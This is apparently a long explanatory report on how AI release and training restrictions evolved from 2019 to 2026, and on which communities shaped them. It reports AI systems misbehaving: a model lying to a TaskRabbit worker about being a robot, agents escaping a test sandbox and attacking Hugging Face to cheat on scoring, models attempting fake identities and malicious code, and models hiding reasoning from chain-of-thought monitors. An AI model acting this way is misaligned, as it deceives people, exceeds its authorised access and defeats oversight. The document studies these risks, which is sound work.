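1. People with a capable model's weights can remove its restraints, connect it to other software and give it open-ended goals.
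2. At least one person will do this, recklessly or on purpose.
3. The resulting system can keep itself running, for instance by earning money, renting computers and copying itself.
4. Nobody can shut down all the copies, or defend against them well enough to prevent a catastrophe.

This overlaps with misuse, since somebody may start the system with bad intentions. But while the police can end a crime committed with a model as a tool by arresting the criminal, arresting the person who started a self-sustaining system would not stop it. Pachocki expects an agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) to go further than its operator intended if the operator trained it to do harm. He thinks this will blur the boundary between misuse and misalignment.

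The premise about self-sustaining systems has some experimental support. *ANCHOR* (2026), a paper on auditing AI agents, reports that researchers found 11 of 32 systems could replicate themselves. It also cautions that such studies test isolated abilities in situations designed by researchers. A system that can copy itself to another computer in a laboratory may still be unable to pay for that computer or hide from its owner.

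The best reply is that an escaped system would face opponents with better models and more computing power. If open-weight models trail the best closed ones by several months, defenders could use the closed ones to find the escaped copies and repair the software they attack. Pachocki considers the need for such defences the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. The reply holds only if people control the defenders' models and a weaker attacker can't do irreversible harm before the defenders respond. The second condition is doubtful if the attacker can spread an engineered virus.

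### Release and racing

The racing argument applies even to a well-behaved model that never leaves its developer's servers:

1. Releasing a model speeds up other developers, because it shows them what is possible and attracts customers and investment.
2. Dangerous systems therefore arrive sooner.
3. Safety research does not speed up by as much.
4. Restricting release slows the whole field, and not only the developer that restricts.

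OpenAI acted partly on this argument before it launched GPT-4 in March 2023, citing what it called "acceleration risk" as one reason it spent six months on safety work first. It also asked experienced forecasters how different ways of launching the model would affect the race. They predicted that waiting another six months or launching more quietly than with GPT-3 would reduce acceleration. Nobody can check these forecasts against what would have happened in 2023 without GPT-4.

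Slowing AI development as a whole may not leave more time for safety research if, as EleutherAI argued, that research depends on capable models. Pachocki points out that important safety methods, such as training models on people's judgements of their answers, came out of work on making models more capable. But this is a stronger objection to stopping training than to delaying release, because a developer's own safety researchers can study an unreleased model.

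The weakest premise is that restricting release slows the whole field. A company can stop selling its best model and still use it to write code for the next one. It loses revenue, and rivals learn less about its work, but its own progress may hardly slow. If only the most cautious developers restrict their models, less cautious ones may overtake them.

### How loss of control entered release policy in 2023

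In the months before GPT-4's launch, OpenAI gave early versions to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit whose testing team later became the independent group METR. ARC connected the model to a program that let it run code and delegate work to copies of itself. ARC then tested whether the system, given a rented server and a little money, could earn more money, make further copies and become harder to shut down. The tasks included a phishing attack on a particular person and hiding traces of activity on a server.

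ARC found the model ineffective at replicating itself and acquiring resources. In one test, it asked a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that keeps programs out of websites. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment. The tests were preliminary. ARC could not retrain the model for the tasks and did not have the version that OpenAI released, which was better in some relevant ways. But OpenAI's preparations for release now included testing what a model might do by itself, as well as what a malicious user might do with it.

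Later that month the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter that warned of "loss of control of our civilization". It asked laboratories to pause "the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. The proposed restriction therefore applied to developing models, not only to releasing them. In May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. The statement proposed no policy, so its signatories could still disagree about what to release.

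The paper by Shevlane and colleagues, also published in May, turned the concern into a procedure. Toby Shevlane, who had interviewed OpenAI's staff about GPT-2, was by then at Google DeepMind, and his co-authors included people from OpenAI, Anthropic and ARC. They defined extreme risks partly by scale, such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. They wanted developers to run two kinds of test:

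- Tests of dangerous capabilities find out what a model could do. The paper lists nine such capabilities, including hacking, deception, long-term planning and "self-proliferation", which covers escaping from its computer and paying for new ones.
- Alignment tests find out what a model tends to do. They look, for example, for a model that seeks power, resists being shut down or colludes with other AI systems.

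Shevlane and colleagues proposed treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming it was misused or misaligned. The rule doesn't require evidence that either is likely. This is cautious when alignment tests are unreliable, but it could also classify a capable, well-behaved model as highly dangerous. Under their proposal, a developer could release such a model only with very strong controls and very strong evidence of alignment.

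They also wrote that even a restricted release of a sufficiently capable and misaligned model could pose extreme risk, and called not training such models the first line of defence. They wanted developers to test weaker models first and to delay or pause training if the results were worrying.

In July, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed that governments set safety standards for the most capable models and discussed licensing their developers. Its co-authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Jeremy Howard feared that this kind of licensing would concentrate power.

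Companies adopted their first threshold policies later in 2023. According to *ANCHOR*, Anthropic's policy defined a catastrophic risk as large-scale devastation that a model directly caused and that would not have happened without it. Anthropic also agreed to pause development if its models became dangerous faster than it could make them safe. OpenAI's framework covered models' autonomous behaviour as well as misuse. When OpenAI began to rewrite the framework in August 2026, Axios noted in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* that many of the framework's concerns had been theoretical in 2023.

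### What an AI takeover would need

In *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models* (2024), Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank, compared the language models of the time with what an AI system might need to take over the world. He defined the risk as the probability that a system could take over, multiplied by the probability that it would do so with catastrophic results if it could. If these were 1 per cent and 10 per cent, for example, the risk would be 0.1 per cent.

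Baum took six relevant abilities from earlier theoretical work: improving oneself, planning, manipulating people, hacking, developing technology and doing economically productive work. Models had some of each, but fell "well short" of what takeover might need. Planning was their most obvious weakness. GPT-4, for example, struggled to write a sentence that still made sense with its words in reverse order. Models could help people with hacking and research, but he saw a large gap between helping with such work and doing it independently.

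Baum's assessment counted against the strongest claims of 2023, such as the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's view that any model more advanced than GPT-4 would pose an unacceptable risk of takeover. But Baum did not rule out takeover. He noted that nobody knew exactly what it required, that models had surprised their makers, and that a deceptive model might hide its abilities. He recommended watching for changes in the abilities on his list and acting more aggressively if they appeared.

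### Incidents in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. METR found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised channel and about 700 had joined the attack, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, OpenAI acknowledged that its models had done this to cheat on the test. METR thought the agents attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored.

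The attack took place from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI did not establish until 20 July that its own agents were the likely attackers. In 2020, OpenAI had cited a developer's ability to monitor and stop a hosted model as a reason for withholding GPT-3's weights, but that ability did not prevent this attack.

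The agents' assignment was to hack, so the incident does not show that a model given ordinary work would attack a company. But nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. Pachocki wrote that the agents had obeyed a ban on tricking people but not other limits. This suggests that alignment training prevents some kinds of misconduct but not others.

Anthropic's models also gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests, after staff accidentally left them connected to the internet. The AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic's and OpenAI's models during hacking tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*. The actions included trying to create fake online identities and trying to put malicious code into an open-source project. Claude Mythos 5 took most of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, but these counts don't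 show which model misbehaves more often because they don't include the number of attempts.

Baum's list helps to show how much had changed. The table covers five of his six abilities.

| Ability | Baum's assessment, 2024 | Reports from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Improving itself | Worked in narrow areas; people drove most progress | Anthropic saw signs of faster progress in automated research |
| Planning | Failed at simple planning tasks | Hundreds of agents took part in one attack |
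| Manipulating people | Some skill at deception | Models under test tried to create fake identities |
| Hacking | Useful to human hackers | Agents broke into a company by themselves |
| Developing technology | A tool for human scientists | Unreleased models helped to solve open problems in mathematics |

These are the warning signs that Baum wanted people to watch for, especially in hacking, but they do not amount to an ability to take over. The Hugging Face agents ran on OpenAI's computers and apparently pursued a test score, not power over people. A system that can break into one company may be unable to survive once many people are trying to shut it down.

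In September OpenAI shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to its strongest public model. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within what its users had authorised. Exame, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that it did worse on safety tests than its predecessor. OpenAI withheld the model because of how it behaved, whereas Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview in April because of what people could do with it. The case fits the argument about faulty aims well, since OpenAI had found a fault that customers would have encountered in their own work.

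### Model 2

In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed an unreleased model it called Model 2. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, the model appeared to be more powerful than Mythos 5. Anthropic's staff used both models heavily for programming, other agentic work and generating data. Anthropic said it had no plans to release Model 2 and that it routinely trains exploratory versions it does not intend to release.

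Anthropic did not say that Model 2 was too dangerous to release, so it would be wrong to count this unreleased model as a safety restriction. Developers have many ordinary reasons not to sell a model, such as high running costs or a better version on the way. Anyone measuring how often developers restrict models for safety therefore needs their stated reasons as well as the list of releases.

Model 2 is also a problem for rules that apply only to release. A rule that requires tests before a model goes on sale does not cover a model that the developer never sells. Anthropic did cover Model 2 in its published risk report, but acknowledged it was less confident in this assessment than in earlier ones. Its most concrete tests could no longer detect increases in its models' abilities.

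In the same report, Anthropic raised its general estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent security incidents. At the time, it was relying heavily on a model that the public couldn't use.

### Why withholding a model does not contain it

A developer can remove the danger from a malicious customer by refusing to serve them, but a model whose own conduct is dangerous poses a risk wherever it runs. The Hugging Face agents attacked from inside a test, before anyone could buy the models involved, so a ban on releasing those models would not have prevented the attack.

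How much it helps to withhold a misaligned model depends on where its failures would do the most harm. Suppose again that a model does something harmful once in 10 million tasks, and that customers would give it 100 million tasks a day while the developer's staff give it 1 million. A failure costs $1,000 on average at a customer's office, but $1 million inside the developer because the model has access to valuable code and powerful computers there.

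| Where the model runs | Failures per day | Expected cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| With customers | 10 | $10,000 |
| Inside the developer | 0.1 | $100,000 |

Release would cause a hundred times as many failures, but withholding the model would prevent only about 9 per cent of the expected cost. If an internal failure cost $10,000, however, release would be the larger problem, and withholding the model would prevent about 91 per cent of the expected cost. Anyone arguing for withholding a misaligned model therefore needs to estimate what the model can reach inside the company.

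Keeping a model internal can also make its faults harder to find, because customers and independent researchers try things that the developer's staff do not.

### The dispute of November 2026

On 24 November 2026, Mills reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest unreleased models could be made safe to release. She drew on more than two dozen sources, who said the models had become difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

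The sources gave two technical reasons. More capable models had become better at earning rewards by cheating, including by getting around safety measures, and they had become harder to monitor. Developers look for signs of misconduct in a model's chain of thought, the intermediate steps that reasoning models write out before they answer. But according to the sources, the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story".

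Mills's sources were anonymous, and she published no test results that outsiders could check. But Pachocki had made a milder version of the second claim under his own name in September. He wrote that OpenAI could rely less and less on monitoring the chain of thought, because models had become better at manipulating their reasoning and could do more without writing any of it down. He added that models also mixed their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, which developers have to supervise.

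If developers reward a model for reasoning that looks acceptable, it may learn to hide its other reasoning. This alignment concern had already led OpenAI to hide the chain of thought from users when it released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in 2024. Pachocki says that OpenAI mainly wanted to avoid pressure to make the reasoning look acceptable, but also wanted to stop rivals from copying the model.

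According to Mills, people inside and outside the companies debated whether to keep future models for internal use only. Companies could then sell specialised products built with the models, such as tools for science or mathematics. This would reduce what customers could do with the models, but the models would still run inside the companies, where staff said they were hard to control. It would also concentrate power in the companies that owned the models.

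Anthropic accepted much of this objection, replying that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Its spokesperson said that the company's responsibility began in training and covered its own use of models. Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow time to improve security. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

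Some politicians still treated the matter as a question about release. Neera Tanden, a former White House adviser, argued that companies should not release technology they cannot control, according to IBTimes UK. Her argument is sensible, but it does not fully address the staff's warning that the companies could not control models they were already using.

### Limits on training

Developers had promised to stop training in some circumstances, but such promises are hard to keep. In February 2026, Anthropic weakened its commitment to pause development. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

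A serious argument for the change is that if a careful company stops and a careless one continues, a worse developer will release the same dangerous system. But if two companies are equally advanced and both follow this rule, neither will ever pause, however dangerous their models become. The condition is also hardest to meet in a close race, which is when delay would be most valuable according to the racing argument.

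OpenAI paused some work on its models in August 2026, after it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached its "Critical" level in cybersecurity. Sam Altman also said that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", Axios reported. Days earlier, Anthropic had said that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed the pause and thought developers should take "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute thought a temporary pause by one company was not enough, and wanted governments to immediately stop the creation of superhuman autonomous systems.

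In September, Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up its models "at maximum speed for much longer". On 22 November, he proposed that developers agree on common limits and promise not to cross them until people could understand and monitor AI behaviour better. Altman endorsed the idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. Such limits would apply during training, so they would cover models that nobody planned to sell, such as Model 2.

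Pachocki suggested basing the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. OpenAI published the logarithm of perplexity for its own models. According to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) and Exame, this figure fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and under 0.8 for the newest models. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to under 2.3.

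Stanciuc notes that new skills came with each of these seemingly small drops, from fluent conversation to expert hacking. Pachocki expects further abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70, and says he does not know what they will be. His case for a limit depends on this uncertainty. A developer may discover an unknown ability only through an incident, so it is safer to stop while the model's abilities are still familiar.

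Exame describes two weaknesses of using perplexity as a limit. OpenAI measured it on a fixed sample of its own internal code, and other developers use different data, so their scores cannot be compared without a common test. Developers can also make a model more capable after the first stage of training, for instance with reinforcement learning, without changing the score from that stage, so a company could stay under the limit and still build a more dangerous system. Pachocki therefore wants to combine perplexity with other measurements and have developers check one another's safety claims.

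He did not say where the first limit should be or when it should begin. In September he had said that auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce common safety standards. President Trump opposes broad restrictions on AI development, so for now, at least in the United States, such a limit would depend on rival companies keeping their promises to one another.

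## Who moved the argument

In 2019, the argument about releasing language models was mostly between a few policy staff at OpenAI and the researchers who disagreed with them. By late 2026, cabinet officials, chief scientists and anonymous employees had joined in. People have credited or blamed particular groups for the changes in between, sometimes only because a member of the group was present at the discussions.

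A community drove a change in release policy if it meets three conditions:

- Earlier view: its members held the view before the decision.
- Route: they could reach the people who decided, or were those people.
- Terms: the decision named the harm they feared or used the remedy they proposed.

A charity that pays for an adviser in a senator's office has a way to influence the senator, but if the senator acts on a different concern, that access does not show that the charity influenced the decision. When two groups urge the same people to do the same thing, both can pass the test, so it cannot establish whether either group was necessary.

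### Policy staff inside the companies

OpenAI's policy staff meet all three conditions for GPT-2. Some people at the company were already thinking about the problems of open publication in early 2018. The policy staff worked at the company that made the decision. The announcement gave malicious use as the reason, and OpenAI staff had helped write a report on that subject.

Several people from those years had a part in later decisions:

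| Person | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Jack Clark | OpenAI's policy director during the release of GPT-2 | Co-founder of Anthropic; since March 2026, head of its research unit on AI's effects on society |
| Dario Amodei | First author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early research agenda for the field; later worked at OpenAI | Chief executive of Anthropic; warned the Senate about biological weapons in 2023 |
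| Miles Brundage | First author of *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) | Co-author of OpenAI's 2019 report on the release of GPT-2 |
| Toby Shevlane | Interviewed OpenAI's staff about GPT-2 for his dissertation | Joined DeepMind in 2022; first author of the 2023 paper on testing for extreme risks |
| Jason Matheny | Founder of CSET, the policy centre at Georgetown | Chief executive of RAND |

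According to The Decoder, Clark told Congress in June 2019 that staged release was a prototype for responsible norms. He left OpenAI in December 2020 and emerged a few months later as a co-founder of Anthropic. The day before Anthropic announced Project Glasswing in April 2026, he wrote in his newsletter that AI that finds software flaws for defenders "can easily be repurposed for offensive purposes". He was therefore close to both of the best-known decisions to withhold a model, but that doesn't mean he was responsible for the second, which Anthropic justified with the results of its hacking tests.

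Shevlane disclosed that he worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI while writing his dissertation, and that he received some money from the Long-term Future Fund and a British research council. He joined DeepMind on 25 April 2022. Thirteen months later, he and co-authors from several companies urged developers to test their models for extreme risks, and by 2024 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all had policies that relied on such tests. Many of the researchers already worked for the companies, so it makes little sense to ask whether outside researchers influenced the companies here.

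### Researchers on existential risk

Nick Bostrom and others at Oxford and Cambridge were worried about advanced AI well before 2019, but for years their concern hardly affected the reasons given publicly for restricting models. Shevlane's argument that people start with what they can control helps explain why. One safety researcher told him that slowing down the whole field would be the right move if humanity were fully coordinated. No institution could do that. An organiser of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, told him that speculating about existential risk was not "an actionable exercise".

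Opponents of restriction also made practical arguments. They told Shevlane that models were too easy to copy, or that nobody could separate the good uses from the bad. They seldom told him that AI was safe.

By 2023, the heads of some leading companies shared the researchers' worry and could act on it. In *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues noted that DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had suggested the industry might have to stop publishing its findings openly. Anthropic had written that it rarely published work on making models more capable, because it did not want to speed up progress.

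Wasil and colleagues cited the unilateralist's curse and argued that open publication favours the least careful developers, who can use everything the others publish. They wanted each company to set up a review board for catastrophic risks, drawn from its safety and security teams. They also proposed that researchers store sensitive findings in private, time-stamped archives, which would presumably let them prove later that they were first.

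Sociologists have studied how this community grew. Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, call it an "epistemic community", meaning a group with shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge. It draws on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and on longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the distant future. They examined four of its activities:

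- online forums and career advice
- forecasting when advanced AI will arrive
- research papers on AI safety
- competitions with cash prizes

These activities reinforce one another. In the paper's opening example, a student joins a university club, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the forums and takes a job building language models. The student realises that the same community is shaping how companies, journalists and governments think about AI. Money helped the community expand, especially in 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried funded many of its projects before his exchange went bankrupt.

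*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarizes Ahmed's work as describing an AI safety community that relies heavily on trust and reputation, and in which a fairly small group has an outsized influence on policy. A close network can spread mistakes as efficiently as good ideas. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* makes the related criticism that researchers who built their own institutions escaped academia's faults but may also have lost some of its strengths.

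This work by Ahmed and colleagues is good evidence that the community had a shared view and many ways to reach people in power. It is weaker evidence about who caused any particular restriction, because they set out to describe the community.

### Biosecurity specialists

Biosecurity specialists made narrower demands, such as tests before release and screening of DNA orders. They were most effective working through the companies. They helped test Anthropic's model in 2023, and Amodei took the company's concerns to the Senate.

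They pass the test for the safeguards against biological misuse that Anthropic and OpenAI adopted in 2025, but fail it for open weights, because the NTIA advised against restrictions in 2024.

The blogger 1a3orn complained that one charity funded most of the organisations behind the alarming papers on biology. Shared funding is a reason to want independent checks, but the network did not always produce alarming results. Matheny has been on the advisory board of a fellowship programme that the same charity paid for, and people have called him a "luminary" of effective altruism. Yet RAND, under his leadership, reported in January 2024 that existing models did not measurably change the risk of a biological attack.

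### Funded fellows in Washington

The charity was Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, whose main backers are the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife. In October 2023, Politico reported that it was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarised Politico's findings. The Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, relied on three senators for AI legislation, and each had a fellow working on AI or a closely related issue. Senator Blumenthal had a fellow who had come straight from OpenAI.

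Many of these fellows came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* reported that most Horizon fellows had backgrounds in AI or biotechnology. A 1970 law allows non-profits like Horizon to pay the salaries of people who work in government. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reported that Horizon started with $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy and received another $11.8 million from a related foundation in 2023. Open Philanthropy had also been an early backer of OpenAI, according to the Chronicle.

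Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the arrangement a conflict of interest because fellows might write rules their funders had a stake in. Horizon replied that it takes no policy positions, does not screen fellows by opinion and leaves their work to the offices that host them. It had placed nine fellows with Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats. A person close to Horizon said some fellows had published essays against the apocalyptic view of AI.

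Few networks had better access than the fellows, who had one of their number with each of the three senators, but the results were mixed. The AI policy plan that Schumer and the three senators published in May 2024 mostly followed other people's priorities, and it made headlines for its focus on innovation. It also had a section on guarding against risks, which Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, took as a sign of the safety community's influence.

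Blumenthal's 2023 letter to Meta about LLaMA concerned spam, fraud and harassment, and Meta published Llama 2 a month later. That autumn he backed licences for AI developers, which existential-risk researchers and company staff had proposed in July. But the senators had also heard from the companies directly, so the idea could have reached them without a fellow. Congress did not enact it. In these cases legislators mostly repeated arguments that others had made, and their letters and plans did not stop a release.

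The strongest case for influence is President Biden's executive order of October 2023. According to the Washington Examiner, Matheny told an internal RAND meeting that RAND's analyses had "informed" a major White House action expected the following week. The order defined dangerous models partly by whether they could help with biological weapons or evade human control, two risks this network had warned about for years. If Matheny did not exaggerate, all three conditions hold. But the order required developers to report to the government and did not stop them from releasing anything.

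Some campaigners against extinction risk think the network was too timid. In *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, Alfour (2026) wrote that most policymakers had never heard the argument about extinction because most AI policy organisations cared too much about looking respectable. He promotes a rival strategy of telling policymakers bluntly, so he has reason to emphasise the failure. In *Politico article on Open Phil Horizon Fellowship and EA*, a forum discussion of the Politico report, a commenter cited the activist Holly Elmore's complaint that many effective-altruist institutions would not fund public campaigns for a pause because they feared losing influence. If she is right, the network held back the most restrictive proposal while funding the promotion of milder ones.

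### Whether the money crowded out present harms

Critics of the network say that its focus on hypothetical catastrophes drew attention away from people AI was already hurting. The journal *Nature* told readers in 2023 to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, said in November 2025 that AI was already killing people through unemployment, surveillance, disinformation and concentrated power, according to *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025).

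One complaint about the focus on distant risks is that money, talent and laws are limited, so whatever goes to those risks is lost to present ones. The other is that talk of future catastrophe suits companies, because it makes their products seem immensely powerful and postpones rules that would cost them money now. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) adds that nobody should treat superintelligence as inevitable. *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix 2024) reports that Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf argued, in a journal issue on AI and power, that the wealth and ideology of "a small cohort of industrialists" constrain what computer scientists can publish.

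One reply is that the concern is much older than the money. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that machines would come closer to dominance as they became more capable, according to Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*. His warning is evidence that billionaires didn't invent the fear, though they may still have amplified it.

Many scientists outside the network also take the risk seriously. In one survey of machine-learning researchers, the median respondent put the chance of an outcome such as human extinction at 5 per cent. Technology companies were also spending money in Washington. Lazzaro reports that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022. That lobbying covered many subjects besides AI, but Meta would soon become the leading American advocate of open weights. These sums are not a direct measure of influence, because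 a fellow working in a senator's office may learn and influence more than a lobbyist does.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the claim about distraction in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI catastrophe, others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. The catastrophe headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, which people in every group thought more likely than catastrophe.

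In one contrary result, people in the second experiment who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The larger third experiment did not reproduce the drop.

The experiments tested what newspaper readers worry about, but the critics also worry about what foundations fund and what officials write into rules. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a survey of individuals doesn't answer those questions. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) looked at the wider debate and found the distraction argument largely unsupported, because attention to immediate concerns had not fallen and had sometimes grown.

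One narrow example from release policy supports the critics. The 2023 executive order left disinformation out of its definition of a dangerous model, though it mentioned disinformation elsewhere.

A former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk asked in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) why people should not care about both kinds of risk. That is a fair reply to *Nature*, but it does not help an official with one staff member decide what to test.

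### What researchers on present harms wanted

Researchers who study bias and other present harms often criticised talk of extinction, but they didn't simply oppose restriction. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) finds that they and safety researchers both criticise the spread of AI without limits. They also created a restriction of their own in 2020, when NeurIPS began to require authors to describe the broader effects of their work and introduced an ethical review. Shevlane explains that such a review can deny a paper the prestige of publication if, for example, its authors claim to predict criminality from photographs of faces.

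That restriction had a different purpose from OpenAI's. A false claim about faces and crime does harm when people believe it, even if nobody downloads the software. Refusing to endorse the paper might help, but keeping the weights private does not.

These researchers often wanted developers of large language models to disclose more. They need to know what a model learned from to find its biases, and they don't trust companies to examine their own products. Someone with this view can want both stricter rules on using AI to screen job applicants and publication of the model's training data. Restricting access to the model may work against both aims, because it leaves the company in charge and prevents outsiders from checking it.

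Researchers who studied present harms had more influence at conferences than over the decisions of large companies. Some worked at DeepMind, but their 2021 list of risks recommended limits on access as only one measure among many. The thresholds that large companies set later mainly covered weapons, hacking and autonomous AI.

They also seldom worked with safety researchers. Roytburg and Miller studied 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, and found that 83 per cent of collaborations were between researchers in the same field. About 5 per cent of papers accounted for more than 85 per cent of the connections between the two fields. The division is less complete than these figures suggest. The study sorted papers by keywords and left out preprints, and 51 per cent of researchers with at least two papers had used the vocabulary of both fields.

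Definitions of AI safety reinforce the separation. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) observes that people often define the field by catastrophic harm, which excludes much work on fairness, and argues against drawing such a sharp line.

### Why open-source developers split

Open-source developers agreed that models like GPT-2 should be published, but for different reasons that led to different conclusions as models improved. Connor Leahy's group EleutherAI wanted to help safety research, while Jeremy Howard wanted to keep power from being concentrated in a few companies. Leahy's reason supports publishing only until a model becomes too dangerous to study in the open, but Howard's becomes stronger as models become more powerful.

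Leahy did not support regulation at first. He told Shevlane that coordinating AI developers was "hopelessly intractable", and compared the problem to climate change. He thought making solar panels cheap would achieve more than asking countries to cut emissions, so he wanted to find cheap ways to build advanced AI safely.

Supporters of open models had the most influence on the argument in 2024. They had argued for years that critics should show what harm open weights add, and academics such as Sayash Kapoor turned this into a method. Existential-risk researchers had helped to get open weights onto the government's agenda. But after inviting public comments, the NTIA used their opponents' marginal-risk approach in its report and recommended no restrictions.

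### Security experts, officials and employees in 2026

Computer-security specialists had long held that whoever finds a flaw should give the people responsible time to repair it before making it public. Anthropic followed this principle when it gave Claude Mythos Preview to defenders first, and several of its partners were security companies. This is one of the clearest cases of a developer adopting a remedy that came from a particular community.

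National-security officials are a separate group from security experts, many of whom sided with Anthropic against the Commerce Department's order in June 2026. The officials had the power to act themselves. But they had probably not held their view for long, because the same administration had rescinded controls on exporting model weights a year earlier.

There is no published evidence that any of the funded fellows proposed the order, and it hurt a company that VentureBeat's *AI and policy leaders debate web of effective altruism in AI security* describes as well known for its ties to effective altruism. The Washington Examiner reports that one fellow had worked at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, where he studied how export controls might reduce combined risks from AI and biology, but this background does not show that he influenced the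 order.

By then government agencies such as the British AI Security Institute were also producing much of the evidence, whereas in 2019 OpenAI had mostly assessed its own decision.

Company employees became leading voices later in the year. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits on training, and staff at OpenAI and Anthropic told the reporter Mills that their strongest models might be impossible to release safely. Employees had the most direct route to influencing the companies' decisions, and OpenAI had already shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of how it behaved. But the companies have not agreed to stop training new models, as some staff demanded.

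Some of these employees may have followed the path that Ahmed and colleagues describe, from a student club to a job building language models. If so, they could have brought their fears with them. The companies' tests could also have made them afraid. Mills's sources were anonymous, so outsiders cannot check which of them were already worried when hired.

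## New evidence or new framing

The doubt about where employees' fears came from applies to every change in the reasons for restricting models since 2019. There are three possible explanations:

- Evidence: tests or incidents revealed new abilities or harms, and developers and governments changed their grounds in response.
- Framing: people knew much the same facts as before but described them under a new heading, as when David Sacks called a model that finds software flaws a cyber weapon.
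- Interest: developers and governments named whichever ground gave them a commercial or political advantage.

| Explanation | When a new ground should appear | What people should do when results contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | After a test or an incident | Weaken it or drop it |
| Framing | When the speakers or the audience change, even without a new test | Keep it, and say that the danger lies with the next model |
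| Interest | When it helps with a launch, a funding round or a political dispute | Keep it while it pays, and drop it when release pays better |

Timing alone cannot show whether a new reason came from new evidence or new framing, because a trend is also evidence. Someone who saw each language model write better than the last could reasonably warn of machine-written propaganda before any existed. A warning is more useful if it comes with a date, because anyone can check it when the time is up. In 2019 Jack Clark expected models to be ready for propaganda in one or two years, and in 2023 Dario Amodei expected misuse in biology to become a serious danger in two to three years. If people postpone the date after every reassuring test, the framing explanation becomes more likely.

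### Which came first

Direct evidence here means a published test or a known incident in which a model did the harmful thing or made it easier for people to do, so forecasts do not count.

| Ground | First stated as a reason for restriction | First restriction resting on it | First direct evidence | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
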